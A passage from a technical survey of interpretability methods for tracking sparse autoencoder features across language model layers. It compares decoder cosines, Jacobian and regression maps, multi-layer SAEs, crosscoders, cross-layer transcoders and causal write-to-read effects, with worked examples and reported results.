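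The lens is much less reliable in early layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its readings were mostly noise, and its token directions were nearly perpendicular to those of the logit lens. Over the next fifth or so of the network, the average cosine between the two sets of directions rose to about 0.7, and it approached 1 in the last few layers. Decoder cosines computed with and without the map should therefore agree closely near the output, and the map should make the most difference in the middle of the network.

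Moving vectors to the final layer can also make different features look alike. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, computed the average Jacobian for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found that a small number of directions account for most of its effect on the output. Suppose the Jacobian stretches one direction tenfold and leaves a second unchanged. The perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Unrelated features will have higher cosines by chance after such a map, so the baseline should come from mismatched features moved by the same matrices. Noroozi and colleagues caution that directions with little effect on the output aren't necessarily meaningless or irrelevant in every context.

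The vocabulary can also be used to map vectors between two intermediate layers. *J-CoT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses Jacobian lens directions, with one direction per token at each layer. It writes a layer-A vector as a sparse, non-negative sum of layer-A directions, then applies the same coefficients to the layer-B directions for the same tokens. For example, a feature that is 0.7 "French" plus 0.5 "Paris" at layer A would map to 0.7 times layer B's "French" direction plus 0.5 times its "Paris" direction.

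Wu and colleagues prove that the error stays small if the coefficients can be recovered accurately at each layer from the vector they produce. They developed the method to pass information between steps of reasoning, and it would lose a great deal if used to match features. Gurnee and colleagues found that a sum of 16 lens directions captured only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of a typical concept vector. A sum that captures 6.5 percent of a vector's squared length has a cosine of about 0.25 with the full vector, even before any error from moving it between layers.

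### Comparisons that a rotation leaves unchanged

A researcher can avoid estimating the map M by describing each feature in terms of its similarities to other features in the same layer. Rotating all of a layer's directions together doesn't change these similarities.

In the swap example, French and code are perpendicular at both layers, so their similarity to each other can't distinguish them. A third feature that is easy to match between the layers can. Suppose a feature for French programming tutorials has the direction (0.9, 0.44) at layer A and (0.44, 0.9) at layer B. At both layers, its cosine is 0.9 with French and 0.44 with code, so we can match French and code correctly without knowing about the swap.

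With n such anchor features, aₖ at layer A and bₖ at layer B, the features to be matched have the profiles

pᵢ = (vᵢ · a₁, …, vᵢ · aₙ)

qⱼ = (wⱼ · b₁, …, wⱼ · bₙ)

and the best match is the pair with the most similar profiles. The anchors have to come from another method, such as very high co-activation, and wrong anchors would distort every profile. Too few anchors would also leave some features indistinguishable, since the profiles can't show differences perpendicular to all the anchors. Feature splitting remains a problem too, because it changes the decoder vectors themselves.

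Tokens are the same at every layer, so they can serve as anchors without any matching. Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between layers, relies on this. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) explains that CKA uses a table of similarities between every pair of examples at each layer. The CKA score is the cosine between two layers' tables after centring. Rotating either layer's activations, or rescaling them uniformly, doesn't change the score. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) also ignores unequal stretching of different directions.

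It isn't clear which differences between two sets of activations a similarity measure should ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) tested several measures on ten transformers of identical design, each with 12 sublayers, trained from different random starting weights. The test was how often each measure matched a sublayer to the corresponding one in another network. On the residual stream, linear CKA matched them correctly 73.6 percent of the time and average CCA 90.9 percent. At another point in each sublayer, after a scaling step, CKA was correct 95.6 percent of the time and CCA 85.3 percent. Both measures compare whole layers, so they can't show which individual features match. CKA is better suited to choosing which pairs of layers to investigate.

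Within a single model, a comparison that ignores rotation also loses evidence, because the skip connection makes raw direction meaningful. A high raw cosine and similar profiles together are stronger evidence that two features match than either is alone.

### When one map isn't enough

A single matrix assumes that the model treats a direction the same way in every context. Suppose a block swaps French and code on half of all tokens and leaves them alone on the other half. The average Jacobian is

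½ × (identity + swap)

which sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). Each moved feature then has a cosine of 0.71 with both layer-B features, and the map can't tell them apart, although on any given token there is no ambiguity. A Jacobian for one input avoids the averaging. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses one to break down a prediction of Llama 3.2 3B into linear parts, but the matrix applies only to that input. A compromise is to fit separate maps for different kinds of text and check whether a match holds under all of them.

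A map from each token to itself can also fail because attention moves information between tokens. If an attention block copies the subject of a sentence from a name to the following verb, the map can't predict the subject's direction at the verb. Szablewski and Masiak's test would then classify the feature as newly computed, even if attention had moved the vector without altering it. The Jacobian lens includes effects on later tokens, but averages them with effects on the original token. Gurnee and colleagues also tried versions that separate the two, and another that holds the attention pattern fixed, so that a change can alter what information attention moves but not which tokens it moves information between. Results for reading concepts were fairly similar across these versions. Someone tracing a feature may still prefer to separate effects on the original token from effects on later ones,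 because they follow different routes through the model.

Regression maps are also less accurate for rare concepts. A map for Gemma 2 2B has about 5.3 million entries, and Szablewski and Masiak fitted theirs on about 150,000 tokens. A concept present in one token out of 10,000 would appear about 15 times in that sample. In directions with so little variation, the ridge penalty pulls the map towards zero, which tilts the moved vector towards more common directions. It would help to fit the regression to h_B − h_A and then add the identity matrix to the result. The penalty would then pull the map towards the identity, which leaves vectors unchanged, so the mapped cosine for a rare feature would approach the raw cosine.

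More data would help with rare concepts, but it wouldn't remove misleading correlations. Test text from the same source has the same correlations as the training text, so a map that fails to separate Cyrillic from Russian will still get a high R². Testing on Bulgarian, which is written in Cyrillic but isn't Russian, would expose the error. Another way to expose it would be to add the Russian decoder vector at layer A, run the model forward, and check whether the activation at layer B changes as the map predicts.

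## Training one dictionary on several layers

Decoder cosines, context comparisons and layer maps are all ways to match features between dictionaries that were trained separately. Researchers can avoid this matching step by training a single dictionary on several layers, so that feature 12 at layer 5 is also feature 12 at layer 20. This removes one source of failed matches, since two layers can no longer have different features merely because their SAEs were trained separately.

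But the researcher has to decide before training what counts as the same feature at two layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) gives each feature one direction for all layers and lets its activation vary from layer to layer. The crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each feature one activation for all layers and lets its direction vary.

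| Design | Same at every layer | Can differ between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | Encoder and decoder vectors | Activation |
| Crosscoder | Activation | Encoder and decoder vectors |

### One direction for all layers

A multi-layer SAE is an ordinary SAE with a larger training set. Lawson and colleagues collected residual-stream activations from every layer of a model and treated each layer's vector as a separate example, so 1,000 tokens in a 12-layer model give 12,000 examples. They trained TopK SAEs on four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They divided each layer's reconstruction error by that layer's variance to stop layers with long vectors from dominating the loss. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as single-layer SAEs.

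Because each layer's vector goes through the encoder separately, a feature has a separate activation at each layer for the same token. The skip connection carries a vector forward unless a block changes it, so Lawson and colleagues expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. To check this, they turned each feature's activations on a token into a distribution over layers. If zᵢ(t, l) is the activation of feature i at token t and layer l, the distribution is

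P(l | i, t) = zᵢ(t, l) / Σₖ zᵢ(t, k)

Its variance is 0 when the feature is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activation spreads over more layers.

Over 10 million tokens, features were active across a wide range of layers. The variance of the layers at which a single feature was active averaged between 54 and 86 percent of the variance for all features together, and it was higher in larger models. But only about 1 percent of a feature's variance was within single tokens. A typical feature was therefore active at one layer or a few neighboring layers on any given token, but the layer differed between tokens. For example, a feature that is active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the rest has a variance of 0 within each token and 9 over all of them.

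Drift could produce this pattern. In the earlier example, a block swaps the coordinates for French and code between layers A and B. A multi-layer SAE would learn one feature for the direction (1, 0) and another for (0, 1), with these activations:

| Text | Feature (1, 0) active at | Feature (0, 1) active at |
|---|---|---|
| French | Layer A | Layer B |
| Code | Layer B | Layer A |

Each feature is active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer varies between tokens, as in the Pythia models. Neither feature has a consistent meaning, since (1, 0) stands for French at layer A and code at layer B. Matching features by raw decoder cosine makes the same error, and a multi-layer SAE builds it into the dictionary. A steady rotation would also keep features from staying active across layers. Oskin measured a rotation of 29 degrees per layer. If successive rotations were in the same plane,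 a concept would be almost perpendicular to its original direction after three layers.

There are other possible explanations. A model may recognise a concept at an early layer when the wording makes it obvious and at a later one when it has to use context. A feature can also drop out of the top K because other features have become stronger, even if its own direction is still present.

Lawson and colleagues tested the drift explanation by passing the activations through Belrose and colleagues' tuned-lens translators before encoding them. The translators should make the directions at different layers more alike, so more features should stay active across layers. The spread across layers within single tokens increased in two of the three models the team could test, but the general pattern remained. This is only weak evidence that drift is not the whole explanation, because the translators may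 leave much of the rotation in place, as their near-identity matrices in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest. Lawson and colleagues still name drift as a significant obstacle to finding meaningful features with SAEs.

### One activation for all layers

A crosscoder reads a token's activations at all the chosen layers together and computes a single activation for each feature. If eᵢ(l) and vᵢ(l) are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature i at layer l, then

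zᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ eᵢ(l) · h(l) + bᵢ)

ĥ(l) = Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ(l) + c(l)

The first formula adds up the evidence from every layer, and the second uses the same activations zᵢ to rebuild each layer with that layer's own decoder vectors. Training minimises

loss = Σₗ ‖h(l) − ĥ(l)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ Σₗ ‖vᵢ(l)‖

A crosscoder's decoder vectors can vary in length, because the length shows how much a feature contributes to each layer. The sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the total length of the feature's decoder vectors, so shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to match doesn't lower the penalty.

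Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 at nine layers. If the penalty sums the nine lengths, the feature adds 9λ to the loss, the same as nine separate features with one layer each. Merging them doesn't reduce the penalty, but it does free eight places in a dictionary of limited size for different concepts. If the penalty instead uses the length of the nine decoder vectors joined into one, which is √9 = 3, the merged feature adds only 3λ. Lindsey and colleagues report that this second version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features. They used the first version in their experiments, and they recommend the second only when finding layer-specific features isn't important.

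### Measuring drift with a crosscoder

In a crosscoder, the cosine between one feature's decoder vectors at two layers,

cos(vᵢ(A), vᵢ(B))

measures drift without having to decide which features match. In the swap example, the French feature has the decoder vector (1, 0) at layer A and (0, 1) at layer B. The cosine is 0, but both vectors belong to the same feature because a single activation controls them. The measure is useful only where both vectors have a reasonable length, since the direction of a very short vector is mostly noise.

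Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of every layer of an 18-layer model. Most features' decoder vectors were longest at one layer and shorter before and after it. Some faded abruptly, but many stayed substantially long across most of the model. Decoder directions were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the vectors stayed long. The amount of drift varied greatly between features. One example feature kept a fairly stable direction wherever it was present, while another lasted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and it covers only one model, but its results are consistent with the drift that Henry and Oskin found in directions computed from labelled text.

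Lindsey and colleagues traced some of the drift to MLP blocks. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output, with features computed only from the residual stream. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. For features present in both, the two decoder directions were only slightly similar on average, and the similarity varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass on many features without changing them non-linearly, but write them along a new direction.

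Decoder drift, like drift in directions computed from labelled text, doesn't show whether the old direction has changed or a new one has been added to it. Training fits each layer's decoder vector to best reconstruct that layer's activations when the feature is active, so the vector includes any new component that appears on the same text.

A crosscoder also can't show at which layer a feature becomes active for a particular token, because each feature has only one activation per token. This was one reason Lawson and colleagues abandoned a similar design before settling on the multi-layer SAE. They also doubted that one set of features should describe a token at every depth, because attention keeps adding information. In early layers, a token's activation may mostly represent the word itself, and in later ones it may represent the surrounding text.

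### Do crosscoder features depend on several layers?

A crosscoder feature has one activation for all layers by definition, but that activation may come almost entirely from one of them. The encoder could read French from layer 5 alone, and the decoder could then predict whatever usually accompanies French at the other layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested how common this is with two measures. The first uses the lengths of the decoder vectors:

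norm coherence = Σₗ ‖vᵢ(l)‖ / maxₗ ‖vᵢ(l)‖

The second replaces those lengths with Sᵢ(l), the average relative change in the feature's activation when layer l's input to the crosscoder is set to zero:

Sᵢ(l) = E[ |zᵢ − zᵢ without layer l| / (zᵢ + ε) ]

functional coherence = Σₗ Sᵢ(l) / maxₗ Sᵢ(l)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With eight layers, both measures run from 1, when everything depends on a single layer, to 8, when all layers count equally. Suppose a feature has decoder vectors of equal length at all eight layers, but removing layer 5 switches it off, while removing any one of the others lowers its activation by a seventh. Its norm coherence is 8, but its functional coherence is only (1 + 7 × 1/7) / 1 = 2.

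Standard crosscoders gave almost exactly this result. On eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that one or two layers drive a typical feature. Earlier researchers relied on decoder lengths, which could not have shown them this.

A concept can be present in several layers even when its feature has low functional coherence, because the residual stream repeats a lot of information and the encoder can read the concept from the layer where it is clearest and ignore the rest. Lindsey and colleagues tried a version designed so that each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. The shared activation was supposed to guarantee that the layers contain the same concept, but a long decoder vector at layer 20 shows only that layer-20 activations change when the feature is active.

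A few tokens could also determine the whole score on the functional measure, because Demou and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁸. If a feature is off on a token but has an activation of 0.5 when a layer is missing, that token contributes 50 million to the average. The measure therefore makes sense only if the average is limited to tokens on which the feature is already active. Setting a layer to zero also removes everything else in that layer's vector, including any large constant coordinates, so part of the change may be unrelated to the concept.

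### Factorised and masked crosscoders

Demou and colleagues attribute the low coherence to two properties of crosscoders. The weights at different layers are independent, and the loss doesn't penalise a feature for relying on one layer. Their fmxcoder design changes both properties.

The first change is to build every feature's vectors from shared parts. In the simpler of two versions, the decoder vectors are

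vᵢ(l) = Σᵣ Uᵢᵣ Vₗᵣ wᵣ

where wᵣ is a direction that the whole dictionary shares, Vₗᵣ is its strength at layer l, and Uᵢᵣ is how much feature i uses it. A feature that uses a single shared direction points the same way at every layer. One that combines several can turn, because the mixture changes with depth. The encoder vectors have the same form. The main version uses a more flexible factorisation in which the pattern over layers can depend more on the feature. Both have about as many parameters as a standard crosscoder.

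The second change is to hide layers at random during training. For each token, each layer's input activation has a 5 percent chance of being replaced with a zero vector, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all the original activations. With eight layers, at least one is missing on about a third of tokens. When layer 5 is missing, a feature that reads only from that layer can't respond, but one that also reads from other layers still can.

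In Pythia-410M, neither change increased functional coherence by itself, but together they roughly doubled it, to about 4. Features with high coherence in Gemma 2 2B included one for US states and cities (6.9) and one for negative words such as "regret" and "gruesome" (7.0). A feature for digits scored 1.0.

Demou and colleagues also tested how well single features classify text. For each of six tasks, they chose the feature that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

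| Model | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both new versions scored higher on classification than SAEs and standard crosscoders in every model. Factorisation without masking scored highest, but in Pythia-410M its features still depended on only about two layers. Masking made features depend on more layers but lowered their scores by 5 to 9 points, so reading from more layers can't explain the better classification. Sharing parameters may explain it, because it lets the dictionary apply what it learns at one layer to the others.

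GPT-4o mini then judged whether each feature stood for a meaningful concept or only a surface pattern such as punctuation. In Gemma, 405 of the standard crosscoder's 16,384 features stood for a clear concept, compared with 3,319 of the masked fmxcoder's. In the other three models, the masked fmxcoder had 3 to 13 times as many such features as the standard crosscoder. The counts cover only these two designs, so they don't show how much of the increase came from masking. Demou and colleagues caution that the judge isn't always reliable, and that their main results come from one training run per design and model.

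The shared parts of an fmxcoder make drift harder to measure because they limit how each feature's direction can change with depth. The decoder cosines therefore depend partly on the factorisation, and comparing them with those from a standard crosscoder would show how much. A masked standard crosscoder would be a useful third case, since it has no shared parts.

### Routing each token to one layer

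RouteSAE, from Shi and colleagues, is closer to the multi-layer SAE in that it has one set of directions for all layers, but it encodes only one layer's activation per token. A small network called a router adds up the token's activations from the layers in the middle half of the model, gives each of those layers a probability, and selects the most probable one. A single TopK SAE then encodes the activation from that layer.

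In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features per token, RouteSAE extracted 22.5 percent more interpretable features than a single-layer SAE and had a 22.3 percent higher interpretability score. Some of the extra features may come simply from seeing more layers, because choosing the layer at random sometimes produced even more. With random choice, though, the number fell faster as more features were active at once. The crosscoder produced only about 200 interpretable features, compared with more than 4,000 for RouteSAE. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their activation threshold may not suit crosscoders, and that they had to build their crosscoder without official code. RouteSAE puts features from several depths in one list, but it can't show whether a concept persists across layers, because it never encodes the same token at two layers.

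### Cross-layer transcoders

Crosscoders describe the activations at each layer, but they don't explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studied this in a small model trained on children's stories by keeping only the crosscoder feature with the largest input to each MLP neuron. This preserved about 10 percent of the performance achieved with all the features, so most of the computation depended on several features acting on the same neuron. Penalizing such combinations during training raised the figure to 63 percent.

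Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) model the computation itself. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output through sparse features. In a CLT, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If zᵢ(s) is the activation of a feature that reads from layer s, and vᵢ(s→l) is what it writes at layer l, the predicted MLP output is

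ŷ(l) = Σ_(s ≤ l) Σᵢ zᵢ(s) vᵢ(s→l)

Lindsey and colleagues tried an early version of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Anthropic later used to trace circuits. A dictionary shared across layers needs only one feature for a concept that persists through them. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical circuit in which two concepts combine to form a third and all three persist over several layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 features to represent this circuit, while an ideal cross-layer dictionary would need three.

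The same flexibility can hide steps that the model takes. Leaving attention aside, suppose the model answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps: the MLP at layer 5 derives Texas from Dallas, and the MLP at layer 10 derives Austin from Texas. A faithful CLT would have one feature that reads Dallas and writes Texas at layer 5, and another that reads Texas and writes Austin at layer 10. But a CLT could also use a single layer-5 feature for "Dallas, in a question about capitals" that writes Texas at layer 5 and Austin at layer 10. Both versions predict the two MLP outputs perfectly, but in the second the circuit goes straight from Dallas to Austin.

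The sparsity loss favours the shortcut. If every activation and every written vector has a size of 1, the costs are:

| Sparsity measure | Two-step version | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active features | 2 | 1 |
| Activation times length of the joined decoder vectors | 2 | √2, about 1.41 |
| Activation times sum of the decoder lengths | 2 | 2 |

Once a feature is active, writing to one more layer adds little to the first two measures. The third removes this advantage but still doesn't penalise the shortcut for leaving out a step.

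The loss rewards shortcuts, but this argument doesn't establish how often real CLTs take them. A shortcut needs a separate feature for every city, whereas a two-step circuit can reuse its Texas feature for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. Because the number of features is limited, shortcuts are most plausible for very common inputs, including phrases the model has memorised. One test is to remove the Texas direction from the residual stream between layers 5 and 10. If the model then stops answering "Austin", it was using a step that the shortcut circuit omits. Lindsey and colleagues also warned that the causal account from such a dictionary probably differs from what the model does.

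### Training each layer's features to predict the next

A less restrictive approach keeps a separate dictionary at each layer but trains neighbouring dictionaries to fit together. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) does this in two phases. In the first, the dictionary at layer t learns to predict the whole activation vector at layer t+1, using 64 active features per token. The second phase allows only 32 and works backwards from the last layer. The prediction for layer t+1 passes through that layer's frozen encoder, and the layer-t dictionary learns to make the resulting features match those from the real activation. The final layer's dictionary learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities instead.

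To see how clearly features correspond, Kaneko and colleagues compute the coupling between feature i at layer t and feature j at layer t+1:

coupling(i, j) = eⱼ(t+1) · vᵢ(t)

The coupling from feature i to feature j is how much adding one unit of feature i's decoder vector would raise feature j's score. The measure for each layer-t feature is the share of its total absolute coupling that comes from its five strongest couplings. A high share means the feature has a few clear successors. In GPT-2 Large, the average share was 0.55 for sparse-to-sparse training, 0.37 for crosscoders and 0.23 for ordinary SAEs. A dictionary with one shared encoder and separate decoders did worst, at 0.21. This suggests that giving features the same number at every layer isn't enough to make them correspond.

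Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that these figures partly measure what the method was trained to do. The figures are also easy to raise. Another of their controls learned a direct map from one layer's features to the next and reached a share of 0.77 across eight models, although its features had no decoder for writing back to the residual stream. Some correspondence is also automatic because the residual stream changes slowly between layers. Assuming that activations stay the same predicted the next layer's feature scores with an R² of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the trained method.

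The interventions are better evidence that the features are useful. Removing the most active sparse-to-sparse features changed the model's output more on average than removing those from any other method. Steering with sparse-to-sparse features also gave the largest gains in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. Kaneko and colleagues matched the methods on how far steering moved the output probabilities, so stronger steering doesn't explain the larger gains.

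Neither result shows that linked features represent the same concept. The training target is prediction, and a feature for an opening parenthesis may accurately predict a feature for text inside parentheses. In GPT-2 Large, one feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, but a feature for speech split into one for content and another for attribution. Both links can help someone trace a computation, but only the first looks like the same feature at several layers.

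### Costs and risks of joint training

Joint training needs more compute than ordinary SAEs, though the difference depends on the design. Kaneko and colleagues report these training times in hours on one A100 graphics processor:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 2.1 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 3.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 6.2 | 18.2 | 34.4 |

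A crosscoder takes as much compute as a set of separate SAEs, one per layer, each with the same number of features as the crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues found that, at large compute budgets, crosscoders needed about twice as much compute as separate SAEs to reach the same loss. Crosscoders did much better on the number of features needed to describe a token across all layers, because a concept that persists across layers is counted only once. Limiting each feature to a few neighbouring layers reduced the compute, but performance fell in proportion.

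A crosscoder's size can also be a problem. With 16,384 features, a standard crosscoder for eight layers of Gemma 2 2B has about 600 million weights, and one for all 26 layers would have nearly 2 billion. Adding a layer later also requires retraining the crosscoder.

Researchers who switch to a joint dictionary can't keep using the public SAEs or the descriptions others have written of those SAEs' features. Starting from pooled single-layer features, as McDougall and colleagues did, may shorten training, but the features can change during it. A researcher who wants to understand a particular Gemma Scope feature still has to match it to a feature in the new dictionary.

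Joint training doesn't remove disagreement between random seeds either. It gives a feature the same index at every layer within one run, but a second run may divide the concepts differently. Features may be more reproducible when they correspond to something definite in the model, such as a neuron. In single-layer transcoders with about 32,000 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that 7,600 of the 9,800 features that reappeared with another seed matched a single MLP neuron. In transcoders with a million features, fewer than half of the reappearing features did. The residual stream has no neurons for features to match, so anyone measuring drift with a crosscoder should train at least two with different seeds and check that the same features drift in all of them.

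The most serious risk is that the loss merges features that the model keeps separate. Like co-activation, a crosscoder can't distinguish features that are active on the same tokens. In the earlier example where all the Cyrillic text is Russian, suppose that layer 5 represents only the script and layer 20 only the language. A single feature that writes the Cyrillic direction at layer 5 and the Russian direction at layer 20 would reconstruct both layers perfectly, using one dictionary entry instead of two. The cosine between its two decoder vectors would then look like drift, although neither concept has drifted. Testing the crosscoder on Bulgarian text would again reveal the mistake.

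## Testing whether an earlier feature produces a later one

Matching methods look for features with the same meaning. Someone tracing a computation usually wants to know which earlier features activate a later one, which needs a different test. A Cyrillic feature at layer 5 can activate a Russian feature at layer 20 even though the two represent different concepts. Features can also represent the same concept without one producing the other. If the MLP at layer 6 recognises French afresh from the words in the text, the French feature at layer 6 may stay active after a researcher removes the one at layer 5.

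Two features can activate together because they share a cause, so co-activation doesn't show that the earlier one produces the later one. Suppose the word "Paris" activates a France feature at layer 5 and, by a separate route, a capital-city feature at layer 6. In a set of texts that mentions no other capital and no other part of France, the two features are perfectly correlated, yet removing the first doesn't change the second. Balcells and colleagues state the question a causal test has to answer: across all inputs on which both features are active, how much would the later activation change on average if the earlier feature contributed nothing and everything else stayed the same? None of their four similarity measures estimates this change.

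Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity that compares two features' effects on the model's output. It also doesn't show whether an earlier feature produces a later one, because two features can affect the output in the same way without affecting each other.

### From decoder vector to encoder vector

The effect of a small change is easy to derive. Let feature i at layer A have decoder vector vᵢ, and let feature j at layer B have encoder vector eⱼ. If the activation of feature i rises by a small amount δ, the residual stream at layer A changes by δvᵢ. The Jacobian J of the blocks in between turns this into a change of δJvᵢ at layer B. Feature j computes its score as eⱼ · h_B + bⱼ, so the score changes by

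Δaⱼ ≈ δ (eⱼ · Jvᵢ)

The write-to-read effect, eⱼ · Jvᵢ, measures what the earlier feature writes, after the model has transformed it, along the direction that the later feature reads. Ablating feature i sets δ to −zᵢ, so the predicted drop in the score is zᵢ(eⱼ · Jvᵢ). If feature j stays active, its activation drops by the same amount. Its activation drops to zero if the score falls below the feature's threshold or, in a TopK SAE, if another feature replaces feature j among the K largest.

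When only the skip connection matters, J is the identity and the effect reduces to eⱼ · vᵢ, the coupling that Kaneko and colleagues used to compare sparse dictionaries. A single matrix multiplication computes it for every pair of features, so it takes no more computation than decoder cosine.

Decoder cosine compares what two features write, but the later feature's decoder vector doesn't affect whether that feature is active, so it doesn't appear in the formula. Decoder cosine and the formula agree when a feature's encoder and decoder vectors point the same way, and they can differ greatly when the encoder has to distinguish overlapping features. Suppose layer B has a French feature with decoder vector (1, 0) and a French recipe feature with decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). The French feature can ignore recipes by using the encoder vector (1, −0.75), since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

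| Earlier feature writes | Decoder cosine with French | Write-to-read effect on French |
|---|---|---|
| French, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| French recipes, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cooking, (0, 1) | 0 | −0.75 |

The recipe feature has no effect even though its cosine is fairly high, while the cooking feature suppresses French with a cosine of zero. Flow graphs built from decoder cosine would not show either result.

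The blocks between the layers can change the result further. In the earlier example, a block swaps the coordinates for French and code, so the French feature writes (1, 0) at layer A but reads (0, 1) at layer B. The skip connection contributes 0 to the effect of the first on the second, and the block contributes 1. The code feature at layer B reads (1, 0), so the skip connection contributes 1 and the block contributes −1, for a total of 0. Because eⱼ · vᵢ includes only the skip connection's contribution, using it alone would link French at layer A to code at layer B.

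J also depends on the token, so the same pair of features can have a strong link in one text and none in another. Averaging J over many tokens, as Noroozi and colleagues do, gives only a typical effect. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a similar dependence in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. Each feature keeps one decoder vector across blocks and steps, but its effect varies with the Jacobian of the later computation.

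### Jacobians between SAE features

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, derive the effect exactly for one MLP block and its skip connection. If W_in and W_out are the MLP's input and output weights, the effect of feature i on feature j is

eⱼ · vᵢ + eⱼ · (W_out D₂ W_in D₁ vᵢ)

The first term is the skip connection's contribution and the second is the MLP's. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices holding the slopes of the normalisation step and of the MLP's neurons at the current token. The formula applies when both features are active; otherwise the derivative is zero. It also relies on a modified model, because ordinary layer normalisation mixes all the coordinates. Fillingham and colleagues replaced it with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, then fine-tuned the model.

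Attention is much harder to handle this way, because every token position can affect later ones. The full Jacobian of one attention block in GPT-2 small, with 1,024 tokens, would take about 2.25 terabytes to store. To rank links between features, including links across whole transformer blocks, Fillingham and colleagues instead use integrated gradients. They scale all the earlier features' activations up from zero to their actual values and average the derivative along the way:

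attribution(i → j) = zᵢ × average of ∂yⱼ/∂zᵢ along the path

Here yⱼ is the activation of the later feature. The average can detect an effect that the derivative misses. In the earlier example, the output rises only between 0.4 and 0.6, and the path from 0 to 1 crosses that rise. Fillingham and colleagues approximate the average with five points, so a narrower rise could fall between them. They then take the root mean square of the attributions over 576 samples, which measures the strength of a link but doesn't show whether the earlier feature promotes or suppresses the later one.

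To test the ranking, they keep the n strongest links and cut the rest. For each later feature, they zero every earlier feature that isn't linked to it, run the block on what remains, and keep only that later feature's activation. They repeat this for 35 values of n and plot how far the model's output probabilities move from the original. The area under the curve is the SCALAR score. A low score means a few links are enough to preserve the model's behaviour.

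Most of the experiments use a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They compare ordinary TopK SAEs with "Staircase" SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary contains all the features of earlier layers plus a new set. Between 55 and 75 percent of the active features at a layer came from the earlier sets. Across whole transformer blocks, the Staircase SAEs scored 63 percent better relative to the number of possible links, but 29 percent worse in absolute terms, because their larger dictionaries have more links to cut. In GPT-2 small, the relative improvement was 39 percent.

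The write-to-read effect shows that removing one feature would change another, but not whether the model computed anything new in between. Fillingham and colleagues motivate Staircase SAEs by arguing that separately trained SAEs create spurious links, because one layer's SAE may omit, split or absorb a feature that another layer's SAE represents. For example, if layer A has one French feature and layer B has two narrower ones, the French feature has a strong effect on both, even if the model only carried a vector forward. A feature that persists also has a strong effect on its later copy.

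A derivative may not predict the effect of an ablation, because it describes small changes and an ablation is usually a large one. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inside an MLP in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, with a penalty on the derivatives between their features. At layer 15 of Pythia-410M, they lowered input features' activations by 1, when the median activation was 2.5. For 97.7 percent of 10 million pairs of active features, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature. In many of the exceptions, the output feature stayed constant up to a certain input activation and changed linearly beyond it.

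This is encouraging for the first-order formula. However, training had pushed most of the derivatives towards zero, so many of the correct predictions were probably that almost nothing would change. Farnik and colleagues also found fewer linear relations with ordinary SAEs. The result covers only a single MLP, not attention or the accumulated effect of several layers.

### Triples of features in Pythia and Gemma

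Measuring the effect of one feature on another doesn't show whether a third feature had to be present. Droste and colleagues look for such dependencies in triples of features: a state feature s in the residual stream before a layer, an update feature u in the layer's MLP output, and a target feature t in the residual stream after the layer. Their main experiment covers the step from layer 7 to layer 8 in Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with 33,024 features, of which 100 are active per token.

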